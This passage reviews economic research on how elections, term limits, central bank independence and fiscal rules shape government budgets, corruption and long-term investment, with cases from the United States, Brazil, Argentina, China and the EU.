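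About two-fifths of the elections in de Haan and colleagues' sample took place under undemocratic governments. Budgets loosened by similar amounts in democracies and non-democracies, although the researchers had expected that the type of government might matter. The research they review suggests that even an autocrat who is certain to win may spend more before the vote because he wants a large majority to discourage rivals, or a high turnout to show that the regime has support. Masaaki Higashijima's study of 97 non-democracies between 1950 and 2010 found that deficits were more likely to grow in election years when the regime let opposition parties run and refrained from blatant fraud.

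Susan Hyde and Angela O'Mahony found that, in 94 developing countries from 1990 to 2004, governments were more likely to manipulate the budget when international observers were monitoring the election. Buying support with public money and falsifying the count seem to be partly substitutes, so a larger budget cycle can be a sign that elections have become more honest.

This may explain why several researchers find the largest cycles in countries that fall between strong autocracy and established democracy. Shmuel (2020) studied 119 countries between 1960 and 2015 and found the strongest cycles in weak autocracies and new democracies, with no significant cycle in strong autocracies or established democracies. A secure dictator has little reason to manipulate the budget, while a leader in an established democracy has a reason but faces parliaments, auditors and journalists who make it difficult.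 If this pattern holds, a study that divides countries only into democracies and autocracies could easily find no difference between them, because each group contains some countries with large cycles and some with none.

### The election year of 2024

More people could vote in 2024 than in any previous year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) counted national elections in 88 economies that together produced 55 percent of world GDP. In its *Fiscal Monitor* that April, the IMF warned that these elections threatened plans to reduce deficits.

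The warning rested on data from 173 economies between 1990 and 2020. Deficits were on average 0.3 percent of GDP higher in election years than in other years. About two-thirds of the difference came from spending and the rest from revenue. Election-year deficits were also 0.4 percent of GDP higher than the IMF had forecast a year earlier. If both figures are accurate, the forecasters had not allowed for elections and may even have expected slightly smaller deficits than usual. Governments may have published election-year budgets that they did not intend to keep to, but the figures are too imprecise to establish this.

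In April 2024 the IMF expected the world's governments to run a combined deficit of 4.9 percent of GDP that year, down from 5.5 percent in 2023. In 2026 it reported that the deficit had been "broadly unchanged at 5 percent of GDP in 2025", so the deficit in 2024, a record year for elections, was also about 5 percent. That was close to the forecast and smaller than the deficit first reported for 2023.

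This does little to confirm or refute the IMF's warning. If every economy that voted had exceeded its deficit forecast by the usual 0.4 percent of GDP, the world figure would have been only about 0.2 points higher than expected, at 5.1 percent. The recorded figure of "about 5" is consistent with both that overshoot and none at all. The world average also depends heavily on the United States and China, where deficits can move by several points for reasons unrelated to elections. And the IMF made this forecast a few months into the year, when some of the loosening would already have been visible, whereas the 0.4 points are measured against forecasts made a year ahead. A proper test would compare each country's result with the forecast made in 2023, and check whether countries that voted missed their forecasts by more than countries that didn't.

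### What the totals hide

If a finance minister moves 0.5 percent of GDP from flood defences to cash benefits, total spending and the deficit stay the same, so studies of budget totals would all miss the change. Ministers may favour such shifts because, if voters dislike deficits and taxes, as Brender and Drazen's election results suggest for rich countries, a government can gain more by moving money within the budget than by enlarging it.

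Allan Drazen and Marcela Eslava studied this possibility in Colombian municipalities. According to Philips, they found that capital spending, which pays for assets such as roads and buildings, tends to rise before elections. Cazals and Mandon list their study among those in which mayors who loosened their budgets before an election were less likely to win it. The two results are compatible if voters like new roads but dislike the borrowing that pays for them. A mayor who understood this would build the roads and cut spending voters were less likely to miss.

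If governments generally behaved this way, studies of particular kinds of spending should show stronger cycles than studies of total spending, but Philips found a clearer cycle in total spending than in most of its parts. The evidence was among the weakest for capital spending and current spending (running costs such as wages and subsidies), and neither effect was reliably different from zero. Nor was the effect for education and health, which many people would expect governments to favour before a vote.

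Philips suggests that governments may raise many budget items a little instead of raising one a lot. Different governments may also favour different items. Several studies, including some of Indian states and of developing countries more widely, find that capital spending rises before elections. Several others, including studies of Mexico and of Canadian provinces, find that current spending rises instead. Suppose one government moves 1 percent of GDP from wages to roads before an election, and another moves 1 percent from roads to wages. Both have rearranged their budgets to win votes, but the average change in each category is zero, so a meta-analysis of this kind cannot distinguish them from two governments that did nothing.

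Grants from one level of government to another showed the strongest cycle in Philips's comparison, more than twice as strong as spending overall. European Union money for Portuguese municipalities tended to increase in election years, as did central government grants to local authorities in Britain and to Italian regions. Grants suit a government that wants votes because it can direct them at particular places. But the size of the effect is uncertain. When Philips adjusted for other differences between the studies, the estimate for grants was positive in one model and negative in others.

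Payments to individuals offer the same advantage. Drazen reports that US government transfers such as pensions followed the election calendar between 1961 and 1985, but that the pattern disappears if the data begin in 1949. Veterans' benefits followed it from 1961 to 1978 but not afterwards. Each finding rests on a handful of elections, including Richard Nixon's in 1972, which economists regard as the classic American case of manipulation. The findings show that some presidents have timed payments to win votes, but not that presidents generally do.

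The timing of tax changes can be as informative as their size. In Israel between 1952 and 1973, governments cut taxes before elections and raised them only afterwards. A government that does this may collect exactly as much over a full term as one that changes taxes at random times. Philips's figures suggest that the practice is fairly common, because tax revenue tends to fall in election years. Revenue that voters have less reason to notice, such as fees and income from state-owned companies, shows no reliable change.

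Annual accounts can also hide the timing of payments within a year. If a government delays a bonus from March to September, just before an October election, its accounts for the year will look the same as if it had paid in March. Philips found that studies of spending that used monthly data tended to report larger cycles than those that used annual data, though only about 2 percent of the estimates used monthly data.

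Categories such as "capital" and "current" pose a further problem for studying the long term. Visible spending can have long-term benefits, though economists often describe pre-election spending as visible and assume that it is short-sighted. A road that opens a month before the vote is highly visible, and people may use it for fifty years. If a mayor builds it because of an election, the result may be a good investment. The harm, if any, lies in what the mayor didn't build or repair to pay for it, or in a poor choice of road. Elections may also favour a flood wall that runs through the centre of town, but not the less visible pumps and drains behind it.

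Current spending is also a poor measure of short-sightedness. It includes both the salaries of engineers who inspect flood defences and pre-election pay rises for civil servants. An increase in either capital or current spending before an election therefore isn't evidence of a change in how far-sighted a government is.

De Haan and colleagues found that governments in emerging and developing countries reversed much of their extra election spending the following year. About half of the reversal came from cuts to public investment, while the wage bill did not fall significantly. Sacking public employees provokes immediate opposition, but few people protest when a government postpones a drainage scheme it has not started. An earlier study of low-income countries by Christian Ebeke and Dilan Ölçer also found that governments cut investment but not consumption after elections.

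This differs from Rogoff's model, in which a government cuts investment in the election year to pay for what voters can see. In de Haan and colleagues' data, investment did not change significantly in election years. Governments seem to have borrowed to pay for the pre-election spending and cut investment afterwards to compensate. The damage would be similar, but a researcher who looked only at the year before the vote would miss it.

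The amounts are modest. Spending rose by 0.5 percent of GDP, so the cut in investment was perhaps a quarter of 1 percent of GDP per election. De Haan and colleagues are more worried about borrowing. They found no significant improvement in the primary deficit in the year after the vote, and conclude that deficits rise with each election and do not fall back. Their equation suggests a milder effect, because only part of one year's deficit carries over to the next. If 60 percent carries over, an increase of 0.6 percent of GDP shrinks to 0.36 percent a year later and to less than 0.1 percent after four years. By the time the deficit is roughly back to where it started, the government has borrowed an extra 1.5 percent of GDP. If it never pays this back, its debts grow with every election, which leaves less money for investment.

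It is also hard to be sure why investment falls after elections. Governments may cancel projects to save money, or they may have hurried to finish them before the vote, leaving fewer to pay for. Both appear in budget accounts as lower investment, because the accounts record when the government spends money and not when a project opens. A bridge that takes three years to build may cost most in its second year and win votes when it opens in its third. Records of when projects start, stall and finish are better evidence of this timing.

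## Leaders who face re-election compared with leaders who do not

Comparing leaders who can run again with leaders who can't is a better test than examining budgets and project records, which show what governments do as an election approaches but not what they would do if no election were coming. Those records also can't reveal neglect that lasts throughout a term.

Term limits make this comparison possible, because a governor who cannot run again has the same powers as one who can.

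### Why a simple comparison misleads

Most last-term leaders have survived selection as well as losing an incentive, and among American governors the two effects roughly cancelled.

An example based on the model of Alt and colleagues shows how selection can hide the loss of the re-election incentive. Suppose half of all potential governors are competent. A competent governor always succeeds if she works hard and 60 percent of the time if she coasts, while an incompetent one never succeeds. Competent governors work hard only if they can run again, and voters re-elect only governors who have succeeded.

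| Governor | Chance of being competent | Works hard if competent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term, cannot run again | 50% | No | 30% |
| First term, can run again | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| Second term, cannot run again | 100% | No | 60% |
| Second term, can run again | 100% | Yes | 100% |

In a state with a two-term limit, the prospect of re-election raises a first-term governor's chance of success from 30 to 50 percent. Second-term governors, who cannot run again, succeed 60 percent of the time, but only because voters have removed the incompetent ones. Someone who compared only the success rates in the two terms would wrongly conclude that governors do better without the prospect of re-election.

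### Taxes, borrowing and American governors

In their original study of governors, *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), Besley and Case used data from 1950 to 1986. They found that taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor faced a binding term limit, and that state income was lower when the limit applied. In an earlier working paper, they also found effects on minimum wages and on the insurance that employers must provide for injured workers, so the re-election incentive seems to affect more than the budget.

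Last-term governors may have taxed and spent more because they were careless with money or because they were paying for things with distant benefits. The totals are consistent with either explanation. Lower state income is some evidence against long-term investment, but such investment might not raise incomes until after the governor had left office.

Borrowing costs are more informative about the long term, because anyone lending to a state for 20 years has a reason to care about its finances long after the governor has gone. Alt and colleagues used a survey, available from 1973, in which bond experts estimated how much interest each state had to pay on 20-year debt. Among first-term governors, borrowing costs were about 0.06 percentage points lower under those who could run again. Among second-term governors, in states whose rules did not change, the gap was about 0.12 points. On a billion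 dollars of debt, these gaps amount to about $600,000 and $1.2 million a year in interest.

This counts against the idea that governors take better care of a state's long-term finances once they no longer face re-election. But it doesn't show that they invest less, because lenders mainly want the state to repay them.

The comparison of first-term governors relies on states that changed their laws, and a state might have done so to keep an unusually good governor. Alt and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the governors who were in office when the law changed. The effects on spending and borrowing costs grew, and the effect on taxes stayed the same. Changing the law may also have attracted better candidates, which would make selection by voters look stronger than it was. New governors had slightly more political experience after the change, but the increase was small enough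 to be due to chance.

Alt and colleagues also compared first-term governors who went on to win re-election with those who lost or withdrew. Under the governors who did not win, taxes were about 2.5 percent higher and annual growth was about 0.7 percentage points lower, but borrowing costs were no higher. Voters seem to have selected governors on taxes and growth, which affected them directly, rather than on what lenders thought of the state's finances over twenty years. The comparison is imperfect because winners may have worked harder.

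Borrowing costs were nevertheless about 0.12 points lower under second-term governors who could run again than in the first terms of governors who later won. If voters were not choosing governors on this basis, experience is a more likely explanation than selection. Alt and colleagues suggest separating the two by finding governors who unexpectedly gained the right to run again, for instance because a court struck down a term limit. Such governors would have won another term without having worked for it.

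### Environmental spending

List and Sturm (2006), in *How Elections Matter*, studied spending that is closer to long-term investment. They looked at what 48 states spent on forests, parks, wildlife and other natural resources from 1970 to 2000. This averaged about $27 a person each year in early-1980s prices, or less than 2 percent of state spending. Most voters pay little attention to such a small item, but a few care enough to vote on that issue alone, and a governor in a close race will want their votes.

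These voters want more environmental spending in some states and less in others. List and Sturm classed eight states as "green" because the largest shares of their residents belonged to Greenpeace, the Sierra Club or the National Wildlife Federation. In the other states, governors who could not run again spent $1.12 more per person than those who could, or about 4 percent. In the green states, they spent about 6 percent less. The changes were larger for governors whose last election had been very close, with spending about 9 percent higher in the other states and about 20 percent lower in the green ones. Governors who had won by a landslide hardly changed their spending.

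The prospect of re-election therefore held environmental spending down in some states and kept it up in others. Selection cannot easily explain why spending fell in the green states during governors' last terms, because voters there should have re-elected the governors who cared most about the environment, and those governors should have spent more once they could not run again. If the same logic applies to flood defences, a governor who needs the votes of people living beside the river may build them only while she can still run.

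The result for the green states is fragile, however. Only four of the eight (California, Colorado, Maine and Oregon) had lasting term limits, and California and Colorado adopted theirs in 1990, so the estimate depends on very few governors. When List and Sturm classed ten or more states as green, the fall was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The increase in the other states was more robust. Some of this spending, such as money for new parks, also brings quick benefits.

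Most of the change in environmental spending came from moving money within the budget. Besley and Case found that a binding term limit changed total taxes and spending by only 1 to 2 percent of their averages, whereas many of List and Sturm's estimates for environmental spending exceed 10 percent. Elections may therefore affect how governments divide their budgets much more than the total they spend.

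### Corruption in Brazilian towns

Brazil first allowed mayors to run for a second consecutive term in 2000. In 2003, the federal government began auditing towns and cities chosen by public lottery. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2010) used reports on 496 of them to measure how much federal money was lost to rigged contracts, inflated prices and theft.

Under second-term mayors, who could not run again, corruption accounted for about 7.4 percent of the money audited. The share was 27 percent smaller under first-term mayors, a difference of about $55,000 for an average municipality.

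Second-term mayors had also won an election and had longer to learn how to steal, so Ferraz and Finan checked whether either could explain the result:

- **Different towns.** They compared places where the incumbent had barely won in 2000 with places where the incumbent had barely lost. Corruption was 3 to 5 percentage points lower under the new mayors, though some of these estimates were imprecise.
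- **Different politicians.** They compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and who had therefore also passed the voters' test. The gap was 4 points. It was 3.4 points when they allowed for the audits themselves, which had made it harder for corrupt mayors to win.
- **More experience.** They compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had held the office some years before. The gap was 3.8 points.

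Together these checks make it likely that the prospect of re-election restrained first-term mayors, though it seems to have done so only where voters might notice. Ferraz and Finan also counted violations that are hard to detect without an audit, such as storing medicines badly or spending a health grant on teachers' salaries. First-term mayors committed about as many of these as second-term mayors did. The estimate rules out a reduction of more than about 9 percent, which is much smaller than the reduction in corruption.

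First-term mayors also became better at winning federal grants as the election approached. In their first year they were about 6 percentage points less likely than second-term mayors to get one, but in the election year they were 14 points more likely. The grants mostly paid for public works such as roads, schools and clinics. Many of these would last for decades, so a mayor seeking quick credit could still leave the town with something useful.

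Local news coverage seems to have affected incentives and selection differently. In towns without a radio station or newspaper, second-term mayors were nearly 10 points more corrupt than first-term mayors, but in towns with one the gap was only 1.4 points. The gap was smaller partly because second-term mayors were less corrupt and partly because first-term mayors were more corrupt. Ferraz and Finan suggest that the media reveal which mayors are dishonest, so a dishonest mayor has less reason to behave well in the first term but is also less likely to get a second. This fits the figures, but a variant of their model, in which the media reveal what mayors do instead of what kind of people they are, predicts a larger gap where there is more coverage, so they could have explained either result.

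### Longer terms in Argentina

Lotteries, like term limits, can vary how soon a politician faces voters. When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, it elected all 254 members of the lower house at once. To restore staggered elections, Congress held a lottery that gave half of them two-year terms and the other half four-year terms. A similar lottery in 2001 gave senators two, four or six years. Because chance decided who got which term, neither selection nor experience can explain a difference between the groups at the start.

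*Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2011) used both lotteries and found that longer terms increased effort. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, gives the figures for the first two years. On an index of legislative work, members with longer terms scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the lower house and 0.46 higher in the Senate. Deputies with four-year terms attended 57 percent of committee meetings, compared with 51 percent for those with two-year terms. They also got almost twice as many bills passed.

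The evidence suggests that campaigning does not explain why politicians with short terms worked less. Senators with six-year terms worked harder than those with four-year terms in the first two years, when neither group was campaigning. In the lower house, the gap between deputies with longer and shorter terms did not widen in the second year, when those with two-year terms faced an election.

Dal Bó and Rossi instead attribute the result to an "investment payback logic". Suppose a deputy needs two years to get a bill passed, then benefits from it while she remains in office. With a four-year term, she can count on two years of benefits before the next election. With a two-year term and an even chance of re-election, she can expect only one year of benefits over the same period. If her seat is safe enough to give her a 95 percent chance of re-election, she can expect 1.9 years, so the length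 of the term hardly matters. Consistent with this reasoning, a longer term made more difference to politicians in competitive seats than to those in safe ones.

Longer terms may therefore encourage politicians to start work that takes time to produce results. By the same reasoning, a politician in her last term may have less reason to start such work, because she will not be in office to benefit from it. Removing the next election could then shorten her horizon. The lotteries cannot test this directly, since all these legislators could run again. Another limitation is that attendance and bills measure effort, and a hard-working legislator may spend all her time on projects with quick results.

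### Officials who answer to superiors

Leaders in countries without competitive elections still have careers to think about. In China, the Communist Party appoints and promotes the officials who run cities, and usually moves them to a new post after three or more years. These officials need to impress their superiors rather than voters.

*Incentives and Outcomes* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2013) compares spending on roads, bridges and public transport with spending on sewage treatment, waste disposal and green space in 283 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2009. Nationally, the environmental share of urban infrastructure investment fell from about 25 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2006, although the central government repeatedly stressed environmental protection.

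City leaders were more likely to be promoted if the local economy had grown faster than under their predecessors. Transport spending was associated with faster growth the following year, but environmental spending was not. Environmental spending also did not improve a leader's chances of promotion, and may have reduced them. Spending that raised growth after an official had moved on would help only his successor's record.

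Environmental spending worked quickly, however. In cities with air-quality data, an increase of a typical size (one standard deviation) was associated with a rise of about 1 percentage point in the share of days with top-grade air in the same year, and about 1.2 points two years later. Many officials would still have been in the same job by then, so the delay seems less important than the fact that superiors were rewarding growth. These officials were also willing to make investments that last for decades, such as roads and bridges, if the results counted towards promotion.

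Wu and colleagues tried to measure what superiors wanted by searching the web for provincial Party secretaries' names alongside words such as "transportation" and "environmental protection". Where secretaries were more often linked with transport, cities spent somewhat more on it the next year. Stronger links with the environment were followed by no increase in environmental spending, and possibly a decrease. Web searches are a crude measure of priorities, but the pattern suggests that officials paid more attention to what had earned promotions than to what their superiors talked about.

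Wu and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Cities also had a financial reason to build roads, because they raised money by selling long leases on land. A typical increase in transport spending was associated with land prices growing 4.5 percentage points faster the following year, so even an official with no hope of promotion might have built roads to raise money. Research is divided on whether growth wins promotions. Wu and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Shih, Adolph and Liu, which found no significant link between growth and promotion among members of the Party's Central Committee. At that level, ties to powerful leaders may matter more.

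The rewards for officials may also have changed. *Incentivizing China's Urban Mayors to Mitigate Pollution Externalities* (Zheng, Kahn and colleagues, 2013) found evidence that both the central government and the public were pressing city leaders to reduce pollution. This need not contradict the spending figures, because a mayor can cut pollution without building anything, for example by closing a factory. *Greening the career incentive structure for local officials in China*, which examines the careers of county Party secretaries from 2001 to 2014, argues that officials will stop putting growth first only when the evaluation system rewards them for cleaner results.

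If the hope of promotion did encourage Chinese officials to favour roads over sewage works, elections are not the only source of this pressure. Any contest won by producing visible results could have a similar effect, whether voters or superiors judge it. Superiors can at least change what they measure, while a government can't change what its voters judge it on. But superiors have to choose the right measures, and residents who live with dirty air can't correct them by voting.

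### What a last term removes

When leaders no longer face elections, voters can no longer punish them at the polls. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government says that term limits force out officials whom voters like and weaken officials' reasons to do a good job. The Brazilian audits suggest that the second effect can be large. Last-term mayors had no need to impress voters before the next election, and on average this led to more theft.

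A possible compromise is to make leaders wait before they run again. *Reelection or term limits?* argues that a single term, with a right to return later, would remove the reason for a pre-election spending spree without permanently excluding good leaders. Argentina's 1853 constitution required presidents to sit out a six-year term before returning. By the time a former president ran again, voters would have seen how her policies turned out, so she would have a reason to care about their later effects while in office.

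Brazil has a similar rule for mayors, who can return after two terms if they sit out the next one. The prospect of returning evidently did not keep second-term mayors as honest as first-term ones. Few of them had much reason to count on returning, since only 12 percent of the mayors serving a second term from 2001 to 2004 won the office back in 2008. The possibility of returning can encourage leaders to think ahead only if they have a realistic chance of doing so, and even a six-year wait is much shorter than the fifteen years a flood defence may take to show its value.

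Hardly any of this evidence concerns how patient politicians are as people. Besley and Case describe term limits as changing a governor's discount rate, the weight she gives to the future. But a term limit changes how much she can gain from the next election, and her patience may stay the same. Alt and colleagues measure selection only on results that arrive within a term, so they cannot show whether voters tend to re-elect impatient governors.

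Researchers could test whether voters favour impatient politicians by applying the same method to the upkeep of flood defences. If voters do, then among governors who cannot run again, those who have already won re-election should neglect the defences more than those in their first term. Experience could hide the difference, because governors who have been in office longer may also be better at getting repairs done. It would be more direct to measure candidates' patience before an election and then see who won.

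## Central banks, fiscal rules and budget watchdogs

Term limits remove a leader's reason to please voters before the next election. A less drastic approach lets leaders run again but removes some of the tools they could use to win. Independent central banks, rather than politicians, set interest rates, fiscal rules limit what governments may borrow or spend, and budget watchdogs check what ministers tell voters about the public finances. Each seems to restrain governments somewhat, though governments have found ways around all three. Their value for long-term investment is less clear, because a government can obey a fiscal rule by delaying projects such as flood defences.

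### Handing interest rates to officials

When people expect a government to push up inflation before an election, the country gets the inflation without an economic boom. The government would do better to promise low inflation, but people know it will be tempted to break that promise as the election approaches. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem.

Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues (2026) describe central bank independence as the solution that emerged in the late 1980s. If the officials who set interest rates don't face re-election, people have more reason to believe that inflation will stay low. In the United States, the governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) serve 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause".

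The best-known early evidence is a 1993 study by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, which covered 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent ones.

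Public dislike of inflation could explain both low inflation and central bank independence. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have punished any government that let prices rise quickly, and the same memory might have led them to accept an independent central bank. A comparison of 16 countries cannot rule this out.

Comparing each country with itself at different times reduces the problem, because public dislike of inflation probably doesn't rise and fall with the election calendar. Alpanda and Honig (2009), in *Political monetary cycles and a de facto ranking of central bank independence*, set out an equation of this kind:

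money growth = β₁ × last year's money growth + β₂ × election + β₃ × independence + β₄ × (election × independence) + controls + country effect

The election variable is the share of the year that falls within the two years before a vote, because monetary policy takes time to affect the economy. If β₂ is positive and β₄ is negative, the money supply grows faster before elections, but the increase is smaller where the central bank is more independent.

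Alpanda and Honig found that, on average, money growth rose before elections in developing countries with less independent central banks, but not in rich countries or in developing countries with independent central banks. They found no sign that the less independent banks were printing money to pay for pre-election spending, so they think politicians were probably trying to stimulate the economy.

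This is better evidence than the original correlation, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A public that hates inflation might also punish a government for loosening monetary policy before a vote, whoever controls the central bank. People may also hold more cash around elections, for instance because campaigns spend it, which would raise the money supply without any decision by the central bank.

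Independence in law can also differ from independence in practice. Researchers often measure independence in practice by how frequently central bank governors lose their jobs, but a governor who always obeys the government can easily keep the job. Alpanda and Honig therefore ranked 52 countries by how much money growth rose before elections. Countries with smaller rises had lower inflation in both election years and other years. This measure has a similar weakness, since a central bank that always obeys the government will show no pre-election rise.

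*On central bank independence and political cycles*, by Alpanda and Honig, covers 83 countries from 1970 to 2007. Legal independence made no difference to election-year budgets, but budget cycles were significantly smaller where the central bank was independent in practice. Alpanda and Honig found no sign of central banks printing money for governments, so being unable to count on that money may not explain the smaller cycles. Politicians who leave the central bank alone may also face stronger parliaments and auditors, which could limit their election-year spending.

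Political pressure on central banks is fairly common. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* cites Carola Binder's study of 118 central banks in the 2010s. Binder found that about 10 percent of them faced such pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal protection. Some leaders go further and change the law governing the central bank, as Rafael Correa did in Ecuador in 2008.

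### Nixon and the Fed

Richard Nixon believed he had lost the 1960 presidential election partly because the Eisenhower administration failed to stimulate a weak economy. In 1970 he made Arthur Burns, a friend and former White House adviser, chair of the Fed, and in 1971 he began pressing Burns to expand the money supply before the 1972 election.

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) draws on Nixon's secret recordings and Burns's diary. In February 1972 Nixon told Burns, "I really don't care what you do in April", apparently because money created then would come too late to help in the November election. Burns wrote that he was convinced "the President will do anything to be reelected", but also that he had reassured Nixon about the money supply.

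The Fed's decisions fit this account. In the last quarter of 1971, it eased policy by over 1.5 percentage points more than economic conditions would explain. Between Burns's appointment and the election, members of its interest-rate committee cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, they cast 17 dissenting votes, 12 of them for easier policy. Burns therefore seems to have favoured looser policy than many of his colleagues before the election, and tighter policy than many of them after it.

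Not everyone thinks that Burns gave in. The economist Robert Hetzel argues that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power, not on monetary policy. If so, Burns could have loosened policy without expecting it to do much harm. However, Hetzel wrote before Burns's diary became public and did not discuss the estimates of how far the Fed had eased.

Drechsel estimated the economic effects of such pressure by first going through the daily schedules of every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama, where he found more than 800 contacts with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Contacts don't always involve pressure, since a president may want advice during a recession. Drechsel therefore looked for episodes in which contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices increased, and assumed that late 1971 was one of them.

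Ten extra contacts between the president and Federal Reserve officials in a quarter raised the price level by about 4 percent after several years. President Nixon met Fed chair Arthur Burns 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971, so half that rate for six months would mean 17 extra contacts. Prices would then be 17/10 × 4, or about 7 percent, higher after a decade, and $10,000 kept in cash would have lost about $650 in purchasing power.

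Drechsel found little evidence that presidential pressure on the Fed raised output, and none that it reduced unemployment. The pressure raised inflation expectations more than an ordinary interest-rate cut does, possibly because people could see that the president was interfering. If this is right, a president who pressures the Fed gets little of the growth he wants, and the public is harmed over the following decade.

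Drechsel counted only episodes in which prices increased at first, so some of the price rise is built into the method. The findings that the rise was large and lasting, and that output did not grow, are more informative because the method does not assume them. They rest heavily on one episode, although adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave similar results.

Counting private meetings also misses pressure that a president applies in public. The Fed chairs' calendars list only nine contacts with Donald Trump in his first term, when he often criticised the Fed openly.

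### The dispute over the Fed in 2025 and 2026

In his second term, Trump has tried to change who sits on the Fed's board. According to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Wants the Fed to Rescue Him Ahead of the Midterms*, his main demand was lower interest rates. The Constitution bars him from being elected president again, so only his party had votes at stake in the November 2026 midterms.

Trump has tried to fire one governor, Lisa Cook, for alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies, but the courts have so far blocked the dismissal. If a president can establish "cause" by making an accusation, the law gives governors little protection. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported in October that Trump had set up a committee to investigate her and planned a White House hearing for 5 November. The White House later moved the hearing to December.

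Fed officials have also acted to protect the institution. In December 2025 the board voted unanimously to reappoint presidents of its regional banks, who help to set interest rates. A board full of Trump's allies might have refused to reappoint them, and Ma (2025), in *The Fed just ‘Trump-proofed’ itself with a unanimous move*, presents the vote as a way to pre-empt a shake-up.

Jerome Powell stayed on as a governor after Kevin Warsh replaced him as chair in 2026, so Trump could not fill Powell's seat on the board. Williams (2026) warned in *Who really controls the Fed board?* that Powell's presence and the lack of explicit rules about how the board runs itself could lead to a power struggle.

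Replacing the Fed chair does not seem to have given Trump control of interest rates. In mid-September, about seven weeks before the midterms, National Journal's *Is this the moment Warsh asserts his independence?* (2026) reported that the Fed was widely expected to raise them.

The Fed also regulates banks, and Vigna (2026), in *The Federal Reserve's not-quite-as-independent independence*, suggests that Trump may use this role to gain influence over the Fed. Regulation may be easier to influence than interest rates, and voters will notice if it makes mortgages easier to get. During credit booms in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014, regulators were less likely to tighten limits on mortgages and consumer credit before elections, and there was little sign that central banks resisted electoral pressure better than other regulators.

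Trump became less likely to change the makeup of the Fed's board when Democrats won the Senate, which must confirm new governors. In *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, Irwin (2026) expects the new Senate to reject nominees it considers too close to the administration, even if Trump removes Cook, whose term runs to 2038. So the Fed's independence depends partly on who wins elections, even though that independence is meant to keep elections from affecting monetary policy.

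### Limits on borrowing and spending

Even when a central bank is fully independent, the government still controls taxes and spending, where researchers have found most of the evidence of election-year manipulation. Fiscal rules are standing legal limits on deficits, debt or spending. The European Union's best-known rules limit government deficits to 3 percent of GDP and public debt to 60 percent. *National elections and sub-national electoral cycles* (López-Villavicencio and Oriola, 2025) reports that more than 100 countries had fiscal rules by 2021, up from about 20 in 1995.

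One of Italy's fiscal rules applied only to municipalities with more than 5,000 inhabitants, so its effect can be tested by comparing them with smaller ones. Roberto Bonfatti and Lorenzo Forni found in 2019 that municipalities increased capital spending before elections, but by much less where the rule applied. The comparison is imperfect because mayors' salaries also rise at 5,000 inhabitants, so the larger municipalities may attract different candidates.

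Gootjes and colleagues studied 77 countries from 1984 to 2015 and found that strong fiscal rules dampen political budget cycles. An early version of their study tied this result to the years after the global financial crisis. De Haan and colleagues found that strong rules also went with weaker cycles in emerging and developing countries. But governments that adopt strong rules might have been careful without them.

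*Do Fiscal Rules Cause Fiscal Discipline Over the Electoral Cycle?*, an IMF working paper on 67 developing countries between 1985 and 2007, tries to solve this problem. Countries often adopt fiscal rules after their neighbours do, so the researchers used neighbours' rules to predict whether a country would have one. They found that rules reduced public consumption in election years by about a third of its normal variation. This approach works only if neighbours' rules are otherwise unrelated to a country's budget, but neighbouring countries often go through the same recessions and debt crises.

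The European evidence suggests that strong rules also change what governments do to win votes. López-Villavicencio and Oriola studied 237 regions in 25 EU countries from 1995 to 2022, using an index of how strictly each country designs and enforces its rules. Their estimates imply the following changes in years with a national election:

| Strength of fiscal rules | Growth in public spending per person | Growth in income and wealth taxes per person |
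|---|---|---|
| Slightly below average (index of 0) | +1.0 percentage points | +0.2 points |
| Above average (index of 1) | +0.4 points | −1.3 points |
| Strongest in the data (index of 2.7) | −0.7 points | −3.8 points |

In a typical year, spending grew by about 4.1 percent and these taxes by about 4.3 percent, so under the strongest rules tax revenue almost stopped growing in election years. One likely reason is that many rules limit spending more tightly than they limit tax cuts. A rule of this kind makes cutting taxes easier relative to funding flood defences.

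The evidence that fiscal rules shift governments towards tax cuts is stronger than the evidence that they restrain spending. López-Villavicencio and Oriola used the rules of economically similar countries to predict each country's own. When they used the country's own past rules instead, they no longer found that rules reduced election-year spending, but the tax result held. A standard statistical check also fails, which suggests that similar countries' rules may be related to regional budgets other than through the country's own rules.

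It is also uncertain whether the tax cuts are an attempt to win votes. With rules slightly weaker than average, taxes grew 3.1 points more slowly in the year before an election if the head of government was running again, and 2.7 points faster if not, as one would expect if leaders were seeking re-election. Under the strongest rules, however, tax growth fell by 8 points when the leader was not running and by about 3 points when the leader was. A departing leader might cut taxes to help the party, but it is hard to see why that cut would be larger than one made by a leader seeking re-election.

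### Getting around the rules

Governments can choose when to bind themselves with fiscal rules. Between 1985 and 2020, 99 countries had an average of 1.17 fiscal rules in force. The average was about 0.06 lower in the year before a presidential election, or one rule fewer for every 17 countries. The fall before legislative elections was slightly smaller.

This probably reflects governments delaying new rules until after the vote more than it reflects them dropping old ones. Countries strengthened their rules 151 times in this period, but rules lapsed or went unapplied only 23 times. Nine of those 23 cases came in the year before an election, compared with about six to eight expected by chance.

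The study behind these figures argues that governments have most reason to loosen the rules when an election is uncertain, but it did not measure how close elections were. The effect was clearest where the governing party already dominated the legislature, so it may depend more on a government's power to change the rules than on its fear of losing. The figures count the rules in force and don't show whether governments obeyed them.

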